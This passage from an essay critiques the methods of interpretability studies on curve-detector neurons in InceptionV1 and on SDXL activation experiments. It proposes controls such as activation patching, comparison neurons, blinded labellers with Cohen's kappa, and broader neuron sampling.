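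In a follow-up, they fitted a Kohonen map to the points in a block. A Kohonen map is a grid that bends to follow a cloud of data, so that neighbouring grid points represent similar data. For blocks representing hats, men and coffee, they set the block to each grid point in turn and generated an image. Neighbouring points gave similar images, but the grid's axes had no clear meaning.

The SDXL experiments go beyond the analysis of InceptionV1 because they change activations and observe the output. But they can't establish how InceptionV1 uses curves, because SDXL is a different network with a different task. The researchers also had no independent measure of where a pretzel should lie on its manifold. A curve has a known angle, which would allow a more exact test.

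The experiment also lacks a comparison with images produced by moving equally far in random subspaces, which it needs because almost any large enough change to the activations should alter a generated image. Fel and colleagues argue that staying within the dense regions of a block keeps the images natural. They write that one could calculate whether this is true, but they treat it as evident from their assumptions.

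An informative experiment on InceptionV1 would replace only the curve block's contribution with its value for an altered image. Replacing all the activations in 3b would reproduce the altered image's result exactly, because 4a receives no other input. Suppose that turning part of a circle in the image lowers a circle detector's pre-activation from 80 to 50. If replacing the curve block's contribution alone lowers it to 56, the block accounts for 24 of the 30 units, or 80% of the effect.

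Even then, the block might contain ten separate detectors. Activations that no single curve would produce could help to test this. One example is the average of the activations for arcs at 0 and 72 degrees in the ideal family of ten from earlier sections, with 20-degree bumps. The detector for 36 degrees would be at only 20% of its peak, because it responds weakly to both arcs. But the first harmonic would point to 36 degrees, at 81% (cos 36°) of its usual strength.

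A 4a neuron that relied on the 36-degree detector would therefore respond very differently from one that relied on the first harmonic for orientation. Researchers could feed this averaged pattern into 4a and measure the response. A strong response would support the idea that later layers use a broad orientation coordinate. A weak response would suggest that they use more local signals, though it wouldn't rule out a coordinate that includes higher harmonics.

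### Missing controls

The original experiments also lacked comparison neurons. A response 24 standard deviations above average is hard to judge without knowing how strongly the other 470 neurons in 3b respond to the same drawings. The plain background may let many of them respond unusually strongly.

The 55% figure also lacks a comparison with other neurons. Curves and imperfect curves supplied that share of 3b:379's activation, but many photographs contain curved edges, and neurons that detect object boundaries probably get some of their activation from the same crops. The 55% would be good evidence of specialization if a typical boundary detector scored 15%, but weak evidence if it scored 45%. The team could have estimated the typical score by recording other neurons' responses to the crops it had already labelled and correcting for how it had sampled them.

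Besides hiding the activations from Cammarata, the team could have used several labellers who didn't know the hypothesis. Their agreement could be measured with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the share of crops on which two people agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If they agreed on 85% of crops and chance would give 40%, κ would be 0.75. A much lower value for imperfect curves than for clear ones would show how much of the 55% depended on one person's judgement. Labellers could also describe the "unrelated" crops in their own words, which might reveal a second function that the four classes had hidden.

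The optimized images, drawings and rotated photographs covered the family of ten neurons, but the hand labels and detailed attribution covered only 3b:379. The team had reason to expect similar results from the other nine, because the neurons' tuning and weights looked alike. But Olah and colleagues warned in their article on equivariance that one member of a family may differ slightly from the rest. Hamblin and colleagues also chose 3b:379 for their case study.

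A single clean example does little to rule out such exceptions. If two of the ten neurons had a second function, a randomly chosen neuron would still look clean 80% of the time. Researchers would have a 22% chance of missing both exceptions after studying five neurons, and a 2% chance after studying eight. Labelling 800 crops for each of the other nine neurons would take 7,200 more labels, which a small group could manage.
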